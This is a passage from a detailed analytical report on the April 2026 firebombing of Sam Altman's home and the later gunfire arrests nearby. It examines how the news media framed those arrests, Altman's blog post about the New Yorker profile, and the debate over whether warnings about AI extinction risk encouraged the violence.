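Detectives traced the car to a 25-year-old San Francisco woman. They detained her and a 23-year-old man at a home in the city and seized three firearms there under a search warrant. Police did not confirm that any of these guns had fired the shot, according to KTVU's *2 arrested in SF after reported gunfire in Russian Hill*. The three firearms are separate from the gun a housekeeper reportedly found in Moreno-Gama's hotel room on about the same day.

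The 76 minutes between the two times in the table are hard to explain. Police received the first reports of possible shots shortly before 3 a.m., according to CBS News' *2 arrested after shots fired in San Francisco's Russian Hill neighborhood*, so the delay was probably in calling the police, not in their response. Two days after a firebombing, guards who thought somebody had just shot at the house would surely have called at once. Either they weren't sure what they had heard and may have checked the camera footage first, or one of the times is wrong.

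Police were also cautious about the shot, using "possible" twice in the body of their release, though they called the event a shooting in the title. They must have had some confidence that a gun went off, because they couldn't otherwise have arrested anyone for firing one. None of the published accounts mentions a bullet hole, a cartridge case or any damage to the house. If the cameras captured the whole incident, as The Decoder's *Sam Altman's San Francisco home hit by drive-by shooting* reported, investigators may have been able to see which way the passenger pointed the gun. Nobody appears to have published the footage or described the direction of the shot.

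### What negligent discharge means

Police booked both people for negligent discharge of a firearm, under section 246.3 of California's Penal Code. Despite its name, the offence requires the shooter to fire on purpose, in a grossly negligent way that could injure or kill somebody. Lawmakers created it in the 1980s, largely to deter people from firing into the air on New Year's Eve and other holidays. It carries up to a year in jail as a misdemeanour, or up to three years as a felony.

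Shooting at an inhabited house is a separate crime under section 246, punishable by three to seven years in prison. A house is "inhabited" if somebody lives there, so it wouldn't have mattered whether Altman was at home. Prosecutors don't have to prove that a bullet hit the building, or even that the shooter aimed at it. In *People v. Overman* (2005), a California appeals court held that the section also covers firing so close to a building that the shooter shows a conscious indifference to whether a bullet hits it or the people around it.

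Given how broad section 246 is, the lighter booking suggests that police did not have good evidence on Sunday that the passenger had fired towards the house. They had been willing to use serious charges two days earlier, when they booked Moreno-Gama for attempted murder within hours of his arrest. The release also doesn't list California's offence of maliciously firing a gun from a vehicle, which requires no particular target.

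This is only suggestive, because police choose the booking charge early and prosecutors can file a more serious one later. In nearby Berkeley, video and witnesses indicated that a man had fired a handgun into a home and left in a car driven by a woman, according to The Mercury News' *Two arrested, charged in Berkeley shooting*. The county's District Attorney charged both with negligent discharge and the more serious crime of shooting at an occupied dwelling. Los Angeles County prosecutors also charged two people with shooting at an occupied dwelling in another case, after detectives searched a property and found several guns, Pasadena Now reported. That charge was available to the San Francisco District Attorney if the office had evidence of a shot at Altman's house.

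Police can book a suspect on suspicion of an offence, but the District Attorney decides whether to charge them. Several outlets did not make this distinction clear. Fox News (2026) reported that the two people had been "arrested and charged", while SFist more accurately wrote that police had booked them "on suspicion of" negligent discharge.

### OpenAI's statement

On Monday morning, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the incident was unrelated and had no connection to Altman, and that nothing indicated anyone was targeting his home. The company told The Daily Wire much the same thing.

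OpenAI had reasons to play the incident down, such as reassuring its staff and discouraging imitators. But it was probably better informed than the reporters who were writing about a second attack, because the guards and cameras at the property had supplied much of the evidence. Altman had also just asked people to calm the debate over AI, and another attack would have strengthened his argument, so OpenAI would have had little reason to deny one if it wanted sympathy.

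The police release is consistent with the company's statement that there was no sign of targeting, so that part is easier to believe. To know that the shooting was "unrelated", the company would have needed some idea of why the gun went off. It made this claim about a day after the arrests without explaining how it knew, and police did not publicly endorse it. The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026) reported both the denial and the police silence, and called a connection "formally unresolved".

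### The case for a connection

The car's reported movements are the best evidence that the house was the target. It passed Altman's property, then came back and stopped there before the shot, which looks more deliberate than firing at random on the way home. The house had also been in the news for two days. Police gave the case to their Special Investigation Division. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (Shapiro, 2026) reports that OpenAI had named the special investigations unit as one of two leading the firebombing inquiry, so police probably considered a link. The lighter booking came after those investigators had taken over.

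The same facts could also fit an explanation in which the two people were not targeting Altman. Police found them at a home nearby, so they may have had an ordinary reason to drive along that street more than once. They may also have stopped to look at a house they had seen on the news. The property extends from one street to the next, which makes it more likely that someone would stop beside it by chance.

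The date of the gunfire is weak evidence that someone deliberately shot at the house, though it doesn't rule that out. In an ordinary week, a single shot at 1:40 in the morning might not have led to any arrests, but that weekend there were alert guards and working cameras a few feet away. Most gunfire that harms nobody also gets no national coverage, even near a famous person's house, unless that person has just been attacked.

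A connection with Moreno-Gama himself is even less likely, because he was in jail at the time. SFist reported that police were still trying in June to identify the woman who had phoned his hotel. By then they had known for two months the name of the woman arrested on 12 April, so they presumably did not think she was the caller.

### How the shooting became a second attack

The first local reports, from CBS News and KTVU, drew only on the police release. Both were short items about shots in Russian Hill, the neighbourhood where Altman lives, and neither mentioned him. The Standard's report connected the gunfire to his property, and within hours other outlets were reporting that a shot fired near the house had been fired at it.

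ABC News made the strongest claim among the large American outlets. Its headline described the house as "struck by gunfire" and attributed this to police, and Shapiro repeated both points in her first sentence. The release contains no such statement. An officer may have told ABC more, but her account of the arrests closely matches the release, and she added that it was unclear whether the suspects had deliberately targeted the house. The Independent's *Shots fired at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* (2026) used the same phrase. A Malaysian news app had reposted that article by 3:36 a.m. on Monday, San Francisco time.

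Other outlets made the accusation in their headlines but expressed doubt in the text. Engadget's *Two suspects have been arrested for allegedly shooting at Sam Altman's house* describes what "may have been" a second attack. The Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO's home after last attack* (2026) notes a few sentences later that police had not mentioned Altman or a motive. The Daily Beast's headline, *OpenAI Chief's Home Shot at With Second Attack in Days*, gives no reason to doubt that there had been two attacks, though the article adds "allegedly".

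Some of these stories appeared before OpenAI's statement, and their writers were working quickly from one report about a house that had just been firebombed. The later stories are harder to excuse. On Monday evening, Washington time, the trade publication Broadband Breakfast published *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO's Home* (Lee, 2026). The headline attributes both events to opposition to OpenAI and presents Altman's home as the target of both. On Tuesday, *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels to the Industrial Revolution* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) told Fortune readers that the house had been "attacked twice in three days", although it limited the anti-AI motive to the first event. Another article that Fortune (2026) published the same day said it was unclear whether anyone had targeted the house, but it introduced the shooting by saying that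 Altman's appeal to would-be attackers had been "to no avail", which makes little sense unless the shooting was another attack.

The claim became stronger as other outlets repeated it. DIGITIMES Asia's *Anti-AI backlash turns physical* included the shooting in a headline about "back-to-back attacks", but said the motives were unclear. It also reported that police had arrested the suspects in both incidents at the scene, which was wrong in both cases. By Wednesday, *Sam Altman* (Akbar, 2026), an article on the Indonesian news site Liputan6, said the two attacks had revealed "the perpetrators' anti-AI motives", though no published evidence supports such a motive for the shooting.

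Some outlets reported the denial but still framed the incidents as related. The Daily Wire quoted OpenAI's statement under a headline about a rise in AI-related violence. The Next Web was careful about the lack of a link, but described the weekend as a single sequence of a critical profile, a firebombing, a plea for calm and then gunfire. It also wrote that the two incidents had "bookended" the profile, which came out several days before either one. Among the technology sites, Gizchina handled the point better, saying on 14 April that the second incident was "less clear-cut" and giving the denial proper weight.

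No correction seems to have followed. ABC's headline was still in place at the start of June, and Broadband Breakfast's was unchanged after the page was updated on 11 August. Editors probably kept "struck by gunfire" partly because nobody announced that the bullet had hit something else, and because they had little reason to return to a minor gun arrest once the case against Moreno-Gama was in court.

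### No known charges or motive

The Next Web reported that the two people were still in custody on 13 April. There is no confirmed public record of whether they were charged or released, and the published coverage gives no motive. The District Attorney's office is not known to have announced a decision.

Prosecutors would have had to decide quickly whether to file charges. A suspect in a San Francisco jail must be charged and brought before a judge within 48 hours or released, according to a Mission Local (2026) report on an unrelated shooting. Sundays don't count, so the deadline would have fallen on about 14 April. Police in that case released the suspect but kept investigating, so a release here would not have meant that the inquiry was over. The lack of an announcement doesn't show that prosecutors dropped the matter either, because they rarely publicise minor firearms cases.

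Police had named both people in their release, and most of the outlets repeated the names. Readers who search for those names can still find articles that describe the pair as suspects in an attack on Altman's home, although the only offence police are known to have arrested them for can be committed by firing into the air.

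## Altman's blog post and the argument over the New Yorker profile

Altman responded to the firebombing on the afternoon of Friday 10 April, before the gunfire, with a long post on his personal blog about his family, his work and the dangers of AI. He suggested that a critical magazine article had put him at greater risk. Several journalists objected that he was confusing scrutiny of a powerful man with encouragement to attack him.

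### What Altman wrote

The post opens with a photograph of Altman's husband, Oliver Mulherin, and their young child. Business Today (2026) reported that Altman normally kept his family out of public view, but he hoped the picture "might dissuade the next person" from firebombing the house. He presumably thought that someone who hated him might still hesitate to hurt a toddler. The picture probably wouldn't have prevented this attack, since anyone who throws a firebomb at a home before dawn must know that a family could be asleep inside.

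After discussing images, Altman wrote that words "have power too". He said "an incendiary article" about him had appeared a few days earlier. The day before the attack, somebody had told him that the article came at a time of great anxiety about AI and made things more dangerous for him, but he had brushed this aside. He wrote that he was now awake in the middle of the night, angry, and thinking that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. This suggests that he started writing before sunrise, but it doesn't show whether he was at home when the bottle landed, because a phone call from his guards could have woken him somewhere else.

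Most of the rest of the post has little to do with the attack. Altman wrote that he had a moral obligation to work towards prosperity for everyone, that AI would be the most powerful tool ever seen for expanding human ability, and that the world deserved "huge amounts" of it. He also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". According to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*, he argued that society might be going through its biggest change ever and needed a broad response to the threats from AI, including new policies for a difficult economic transition.

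It was generous of him to write that on the day somebody firebombed his house, but he was vague about which fears he meant. In the passages that news outlets quoted, he mentions safety, the economy and the concentration of power, but not human extinction, which the suspect feared, according to the complaint.

Altman next listed his mistakes. He was not proud of being "conflict-averse", which he said had caused great pain for himself and OpenAI, or of how he had handled the dispute with the board that dismissed him in 2023. He called himself a flawed person in an exceptionally complex situation and apologised to people he had hurt. He added that OpenAI was now a major platform and had to behave more predictably than a start-up.

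Altman was proud, however, of refusing to give Elon Musk sole control of OpenAI. Musk was then suing the company and had asked for Altman's removal as chief executive. Altman mentioned the coming trial in his blog post. In *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world*, Feiner reported for The Verge that Musk agreed on X with a post that called the violence unacceptable.

### The "ring of power"

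Altman used J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* to explain why the leaders of AI companies quarrel so bitterly. In the book, a magic ring gives its owner power over others and corrupts almost everyone who holds it. He wrote that AGI has "a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it" and makes people do crazy things. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* noted that by the ring he meant the all-consuming idea of being the one to control AGI, not AGI itself.

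Altman proposed that nobody should have the ring. He wanted companies to share the technology widely, so that individuals would gain power from it, and democratic governments to stay in charge. OpenAI wanted to be "a voice and a stakeholder", without having all the power. PC Gamer asked why an unelected executive should be a stakeholder at all if the aim was to make AI democratic. One answer is that whoever builds a technology will have some influence over it, but OpenAI also decides when to release its models, to whom and on what terms.

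Sharing also does little about the danger that Moreno-Gama had described in January. It may prevent one company from becoming too powerful, but according to the extinction argument, nobody could control a superintelligent AI, however many people had access to it. Tolkien's heroes destroy the ring rather than share it, which is closer to what Stop AI demands.

At the end of the post, Altman wrote that much of the criticism of his industry came from sincere concern about very high stakes. He called this "quite valid" and welcomed debate in good faith. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also empathised with anti-technology feeling, because technology isn't always good for everyone. He asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" during the debate and hoped for explosions in fewer homes, whether real or figurative.

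Altman didn't say whose rhetoric he meant. He may have meant journalists or campaigners, or his competitors, since he had just written about conflicts between AI companies. If he included the companies, OpenAI was not yet following his advice. Around the same time, its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic had built its story on "fear, restriction" and control by a small elite.

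### The New Yorker investigation

The "incendiary" article was Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, which The New Yorker published on 6 April. Farrow is best known for his reporting on sexual abuse allegations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein. The article was about 16,000 words long, according to the description of the podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026).

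The profile mainly alleged that people who had worked closely with Altman did not trust him to run OpenAI or to lead the development of such an important technology. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that the profile drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, and described the contents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". OpenAI's board had used milder language when it dismissed him.

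One episode in the profile concerned OpenAI's 2019 investment deal with Microsoft. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the passage in *OpenAI #16*. Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was that OpenAI keep its charter's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. Amodei said that Altman denied the provision existed, so he pointed to the text and read it aloud. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei told the magazine.

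The contract could confirm what the provision said, but not how Altman reacted. Amodei, who gave the account of the confrontation, left to found OpenAI's closest rival, though that doesn't make his account false. In the same extract, the article also reported that the board was alarmed to learn that Altman had "essentially appointed his own shadow board".

Farrow said he worked on the story for a year and a half. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that he and Marantz interviewed more than 100 people, reviewed previously undisclosed internal memos and obtained over 200 pages of documents related to a close colleague of Altman's. Many of the critical sources were anonymous, as the NonZero Newsletter pointed out, so readers can't check whether they had a grudge or a financial interest. Memos written before their authors became Altman's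 competitors are stronger evidence than the interviews. But they still record what colleagues believed about him, and some of those colleagues were trying to persuade the board to act.

Altman had cooperated with the magazine. The Decoder reported that many of the most critical details came from his own exchanges with the journalists, including his admission that his "vibes" did not match traditional thinking about AI safety. The reported parts of his blog post do not answer the allegations point by point. But calling himself "conflict-averse" may be an indirect answer, because someone who hates conflict may tell each side what it wants to hear, which both may later call lying. If so, he was admitting to some of the behaviour while giving a kinder explanation for it.

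### Whether the article played a part in the attack

In his post, Altman cited an unnamed person's claim that the profile had made his life more dangerous. He did so directly after describing the firebombing, which implied that the profile might also have contributed to the attack. News outlets interpreted the post differently. The Decoder wrote that he believed the attack was tied to the profile, while Feiner wrote that he "appeared to partially blame" critical coverage. The headline of Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026) did not mention the profile.

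He could hardly have known the attacker's motive when he wrote this, since investigators had not settled on one either.

The dates make it very unlikely that the article gave Moreno-Gama the idea. According to SFist, he checked into his San Francisco hotel on the day The New Yorker published it, so he had probably left Texas before the public could have known much about what it said. Prosecutors also allege that he planned the attack for weeks, and killing Altman had already come up in the January interview.

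The motive in the complaint also differs from the subject of the article. Farrow and Marantz wrote about Altman's honesty, while the published passages of the document concern extinction and do not mention The New Yorker or accuse Altman of lying. The document's list of names apparently covers several AI companies, and a reader enraged by the profile would have had little reason to list people at other companies.

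No published evidence shows that Moreno-Gama had read the article. He could have, since it came out four days before the attack and was widely covered. It might have strengthened his resolve or persuaded him to start with Altman. The letter asking Altman to redeem himself would make sense from someone who had just read about Altman's alleged deceptions, but it would make just as much sense from someone who thought Altman was endangering the human race. Moreno-Gama's browsing history or a dated draft could help settle this. Prosecutors don't need to publish either, because they don't have to prove what inspired him, so their silence is only weak evidence that he hadn't read the article.

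The general claim is harder to test. An article that makes millions of people think worse of a man could slightly increase the chance that one of them will attack him. It could also reduce the danger if readers believe that journalists, courts or a board will hold him to account. The unnamed person's warning seemed prophetic within a day, but an attack already in preparation would have followed whether or not the warning was right.

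### Scrutiny and incitement

Altman soon withdrew the word "incendiary". Feiner reported that, in a reply to a critic on X, he called it "a bad word choice" and wished he hadn't used it. According to The Decoder, which reported the withdrawal before it had any information about who the attacker was, he also said he had had a tough day. He is not reported to have withdrawn the suggestion that the article had made him less safe.

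The word mattered because readers could easily take it literally in a post about a firebomb. Stranger Than, a newsletter, distinguished incendiary rhetoric, which inflames people, from adversarial journalism, which questions those who hold power. It also argued that if AI is as powerful as Altman says, the culture and decision-making at OpenAI are the public's business, and reporters should examine them more closely than they would at an ordinary company.

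US law draws a similar line, defining incitement as speech that is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. A long article about a chief executive's record with his colleagues falls far short of that definition. Altman never accused the magazine of incitement in that sense. His critics worried about a looser standard, under which any harsh and accurate report could count as dangerous if somebody later attacked its subject.

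Fortune reported that commentators blamed the news media, among others, after the attack. Mowshowitz's *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* quoted a social media user called Tenobrus, who rejected attempts to blame journalists or AI safety advocates for "stochastic terrorism". The term means public speech that makes violence by some unknown person more likely without telling anybody to commit it. Tenobrus objected that the charge is unfalsifiable and that each political side uses it against the other. The objection is fair when the only evidence is that violence followed criticism. It is weaker as a general rule, because some speech probably does make violence more likely, even if it's hard to show which speech did so in a particular case.

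Mowshowitz was much harsher about the San Francisco Standard's report on the gunfire, which included Altman's home address and a picture of the outside of the house, according to a social media post he quoted. He admitted that people could find the address elsewhere, but still called publishing it "nuts". Printing the address is easier to object to than anything reported about the profile, because it could help an attacker and readers didn't need it to follow the story. It can't have helped Moreno-Gama, who was already in jail when the report came out.

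Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* accepted the call for peace but traced the alarming language back to the heads of the AI companies. Its author disclosed that his fiancé worked at Anthropic. Altman had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in 2025 he compared the work to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The column argued that journalists had not invented the public's dislike of AI, since the people building it had spent years telling everyone that it was imminent and dangerous. Others blamed the attack on the same warnings from campaigners.

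The column also questioned Altman's promise to work within the democratic process. OpenAI had tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act and had lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill on safety standards for the most advanced AI, which the governor vetoed. During the debate over a later California bill on transparency, OpenAI sent a sheriff to an advocate's home with a subpoena, as part of an inquiry into whether Musk was directing its non-profit critics. In Illinois, it backed a bill that would protect AI companies from liability for serious harm if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally.

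Lobbying is part of the democratic process, as Platformer partly conceded, and a company can support regulation in general while opposing a particular bill. But Altman had written that democracy must remain more powerful than companies, and this record gives people a reason to doubt that OpenAI would accept rules it disliked. The column also argued, more practically, that people are much less likely to turn to violence if they believe they can restrain AI companies through votes and laws. In January, Moreno-Gama had still hoped for regulation.

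There is also a good case for Altman. He was writing within hours of an attack on a house he shared with a small child, and he couldn't know whether the attacker had accomplices. Platformer's columnist was tempted to leave the matter there for much the same reason. TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend* called the post "furious", but most of the quoted passages are conciliatory. He admitted faults, called criticism of his industry valid and didn't ask anyone to stop reporting on him. Even the sentence about the power of words is, on its face, a criticism of his own judgement for underestimating that power.

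This defence works better for the first draft than for the published text. The post came out in the afternoon, perhaps ten or twelve hours after the attack, and Business Today reported that Altman had hesitated before publishing it. He runs a company with a large communications staff and could have asked someone to read it first. OpenAI's statement the following Monday avoided the problem. It said there was no place in a democracy for violence against anyone, whichever lab they worked for or side they took, and the quoted part did not mention the press.

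The critics were right that Altman had no good evidence for connecting the article to the attack. If they also meant that he wanted to silence the press, their case is weaker. He made a bad insinuation under great stress and partly withdrew it, and the article continued to get attention. Farrow and Marantz discussed it on Lawfare's podcast four days after the attack. The Verge's podcast Decoder also published an interview, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. The host added a note saying that they had recorded it before knowing the full extent of the attacks, and that violence of any kind was unacceptable.

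### Altman's later remarks

Altman's prominent interviews later in 2026 were about AI and the pressures of his job. It is unconfirmed whether he has said anything more in public about the attack.

By late August, Altman seemed to recognise how unpopular he had become. In *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman*, Tangermann (2026) wrote that Altman had caught on to being "public enemy number one", Tangermann's own phrase, as opposition to data centres grew.

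On 2 September, Altman warned in an interview with Axios at a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina that much more capable models were coming soon and would be "sobering for everybody" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). The warning went against his own advice to "de-escalate the rhetoric" if he meant talking less about the dangers of AI, but he may always have meant something narrower, such as less personal hostility.

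Two weeks later, Altman spoke about the personal strain of leading OpenAI in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), and said that safety, rather than business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. The headline quotes him as saying, "You get used to anything," and connects the remark to concerns about AI safety rather than to the firebombing.

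## The argument over who was to blame

Altman had partly blamed words for the attack, and by the end of that weekend others were doing so more confidently. Most of them blamed people who warn that AI could wipe out humanity, rather than blaming The New Yorker. Those they blamed replied that they had always opposed violence, and several writers pointed out that the heads of AI companies had been giving similar warnings for years.

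### The accusations

On Sunday 12 April, Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advised the White House on AI, wrote on X that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, quoted another post in which Krishnan called the attack "the logical outcome" of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, whose title he slightly misquoted as "If we build it everyone dies".

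Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told the San Francisco Standard that week that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences" (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*). He accused "the doomers" of having a very dark view of humanity. This is an odd description, because they want humanity to survive and their pessimism is mostly about machines. He also mocked the opposite extreme, people who expect everyone to spend their days painting watercolours in beachside homes.

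At the news conference on 13 April, District Attorney Jenkins asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, without saying whose rhetoric she meant. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI and cryptocurrency czar, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. The newspaper put his remark next to Lehane's, so a reader could easily mistake it for a comment on the firebombing.

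Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, made a more detailed case. She concluded from the suspect's Discord posts that talk of existential risk had shaped "a long radicalization process", Wright reported. She told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric could radicalise young, anxious people looking for a purpose, even if nobody called for violence. One of her examples was *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, a 2024 documentary in which Holly Elmore of PauseAI US urges activists to understand how soon extinction might come. Weiss-Blatt accepted that Elmore never advocates violence. Nobody has reported that the suspect saw the film. His message that "we are close to midnight" sounds like its title, but midnight has been a common image for doomsday since atomic scientists introduced the Doomsday Clock in 1947.

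Others objected to the idea that AI could end humanity. Shoshana Weissmann, a policy writer whom Mowshowitz quoted, said that people promoting it were contributing to the violence and that this had to stop. The newsletter Dossier argued that the ideas that had made the attack seem reasonable mattered more than who threw the bottle. It also wrote of "attacks", apparently counting the gunfire on 12 April. Nothing published connects that incident with fear of AI. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* reported within a week that both people arrested were out of jail.

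### From extinction to violence

The accusers rarely set out their argument in full, but it seems to have three steps. People hear that a few companies are going to kill everyone. If that is true, attacking the head of one of those companies looks like self-defence. So the people who spread the claim share the blame when somebody acts on it.

Some campaigners say something close to this. An article in Lawfare noted that Yudkowsky and Soares, who think superintelligence would kill everyone, also expect somebody to build it eventually. A reader could fairly conclude that the leading companies will kill him unless governments stop them. Many other people who worry about AI are much less certain. Hinton, for example, put the odds of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to Fortune (2026).

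Mowshowitz, who also fears extinction from AI, thinks a few people on his side have gone too far. He thinks it is fine to say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, because that is a claim about cause and effect. He wants campaigners to stop calling people "murderers" or "evil", and to stop saying that AI companies brought violence on themselves or that it was bound to happen. Unlike a forecast, the word "murderer" implies that someone should be punished.

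A reader objected that moral blame is hard to separate from cause and effect, since drunk drivers go to prison for deaths they didn't intend but could have foreseen. The objection has some force, because someone who believes the forecast and thinks the executives believe it too can conclude that they are murderers without being told. Still, campaigners can choose their own words, and they lose little by avoiding "murderer."

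At least one activist also seems to have reasoned from danger to self-defence. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, published a few months before the attack, discussed statements by Sam Kirchner, the Stop AI co-founder. He had said that almost anything he did was justifiable because OpenAI was going to "kill everyone and every living thing on earth". The suspect's document may contain similar reasoning, but the published passages don't.

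The fact that people can draw this conclusion doesn't mean it follows. In law and in most moral theories, self-defence covers only the force needed to stop an imminent attack. A person who thinks AI may kill everyone some years from now has time to try other ways to prevent it. And if throwing a firebomb at an executive wouldn't prevent the deaths, it can't be necessary to prevent them. Much of the reply from people who fear extinction was about that last point.

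### What PauseAI and Stop AI said

The organisations quickly condemned the attack. On the same day, Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned all violence, intimidation and harassment and wished Altman and his family safety. PauseAI said the suspect had attended no events, taken part in no campaigns and received no support from the group. It banned him from its Discord server after news of the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as is routine when the group bans someone, but stopped when colleagues realised investigators might want them. PauseAI didn't say how many had been deleted, but it deserves credit for disclosing the deletions, which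 could easily look like an attempt to hide evidence. Discord itself said on 13 April that it had banned him for "off-platform behavior", Lozano and Oyekanmi reported.

Elmore told Goldman that she was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. She felt people were smearing her group by connecting it with the suspect. She said the public server was separate from the channels PauseAI US used for organising, and that the suspect had never got further in the process of becoming a volunteer. She also said that PauseAI vets its volunteers. Vetting does little about people who only read and post on an open forum, though it protects a group's official work.

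In a reply on X on 14 April, Stop AI described the suspect's question about violence and the firm answer he got, and said that it had "always adhered to nonviolent activism". That seems to be true of its policy, but it is too generous as a description of everyone involved, given Kirchner's alleged assault on a colleague. Guido Reichstadter, the other founder, made a statement after the firebombing that Mowshowitz called "quite bad". Mowshowitz identified him with Stop AI, although the group says it had removed both founders the year before.

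Both groups also argued that protest movements make violence less likely. PauseAI wrote that without them there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, told Goldman that her group gave people "something other than violence to do", though some members were anxious about the association with the attack. Mowshowitz thought the way PauseAI presented itself as the peaceful alternative risked inflaming matters further, because it can sound like a warning of what will happen if nobody listens.

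The suspect's history only weakly supports the groups' claim. He found both forums, and if the allegations are true, neither kept him from violence. Stop AI's rule against talk of violence protected its forum, but he stopped posting once he learned of the rule, and so lost contact with people who shared his fears and might have argued with him. However, nobody can count the people who went to a march and never considered violence.

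Agustín Covarrubias came closest to accepting part of the criticism. He is co-director of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was wrong to blame the AI safety community. But he said that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification of extreme action, so preventing radicalisation had to be "an active, ongoing effort".

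### Why a believer might reject violence

Yudkowsky, whose book Krishnan had blamed, wrote the longest reply. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he argued that violence against AI companies could not prevent extinction, no matter how certain someone was of the danger.

Yudkowsky's main reason was that the people and companies building AI are replaceable. If Demis Hassabis decided to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If Google stopped its AI research, the researchers would go elsewhere. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips that company would have bought. He contrasted this with protests against coal power, where each power station that doesn't open keeps the world slightly cooler. He argued that shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of the people.

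He compared a violent campaigner to the parent of a child with cancer who starts killing puppies. It doesn't matter whether the parent is 10% or 99.9% sure of the diagnosis, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. A reader replied that the comparison would not persuade anyone tempted to attack Altman, because Altman does have some influence on AI and such a person might think that removing him would gain time. Another reader suggested that the attacker may have hoped to frighten other executives into stopping.

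These are good objections to the argument about replaceability. Even a few months could matter to someone who expects governments to agree on a treaty or researchers to find a solution. Yudkowsky therefore also needs to show that violence makes a treaty less likely. He argued that it does, because movements that use violence lose the sympathy of the public and politicians.

A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* who had reviewed the research summarised a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues. It combined experiments in which people read news stories about violent or peaceful protests and then rated the protesters' cause. Peaceful protest increased support by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. The estimate for violent protest was slightly negative, at -0.04, but the plausible range ran from -0.19 to 0.12, so the studies can't show whether violence helped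 or hurt. The commenter was 80% confident that violent protest doesn't work, but only 40% confident that it backfires.

These figures support Yudkowsky's advice better than his claim about lost sympathy. On average, a cause gains from peaceful protest and gains nothing detectable from violence. Another reader objected that journals might be reluctant to publish evidence that violence works, and that successful violent groups can scare people out of criticising them. Studies of protests are also weak evidence about the effects of an attempt on somebody's life. Most people probably react worse to that, although many comments on Instagram cheered the firebombing. Mowshowitz thought those comments came from the general public and had nothing to do with fear of extinction.

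Some readers were uneasy that Yudkowsky spent so much of his essay on whether violence works, as though it would be fine if it did. Mowshowitz wrote that political violence would be immoral even if it worked, and that people stress its ineffectiveness because nearly everyone already agrees it is wrong. According to one comment, Yudkowsky denied elsewhere that he would support violence if it worked, and pointed to his older essay about ends and means. In that essay, he argued that people are good at persuading themselves that harmful acts serve the greater good, so they should keep to moral rules even when breaking one seems justified.

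In this case the moral argument looks more important than the practical one. Moreno-Gama had made the practical argument himself in January, when he told Mills that killing Altman wouldn't achieve much. If the charges are true, he still attacked Altman's home within ten weeks.

Other people criticised the campaigners for being peaceful. Mowshowitz collected posts by accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and others saying that anyone who truly expected extinction would use force. One poster told Elmore to bomb a data centre if stopping AI was so important, and another called the believers cowards. By this reasoning, campaigners are dangerous if they support violence and insincere if they reject it.

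The taunt and the accusation both wrongly assume that a large enough danger justifies any response. Yudkowsky compared the fear of AI with the fear of nuclear war after 1945. People who expected a nuclear war worked on agreements to limit the spread of the weapons, because that might help, rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove that they meant it.

He also told young readers that the taunts showed who would benefit from violence. This is partly right, since an attack by a campaigner would help the campaigners' opponents. But some of the people taunting the campaigners were probably trying to expose hypocrisy rather than get somebody hurt. Yudkowsky called the worst of them bad apples and said accelerationists in general did not share the sentiment.

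### The TIME article and enforcement by force

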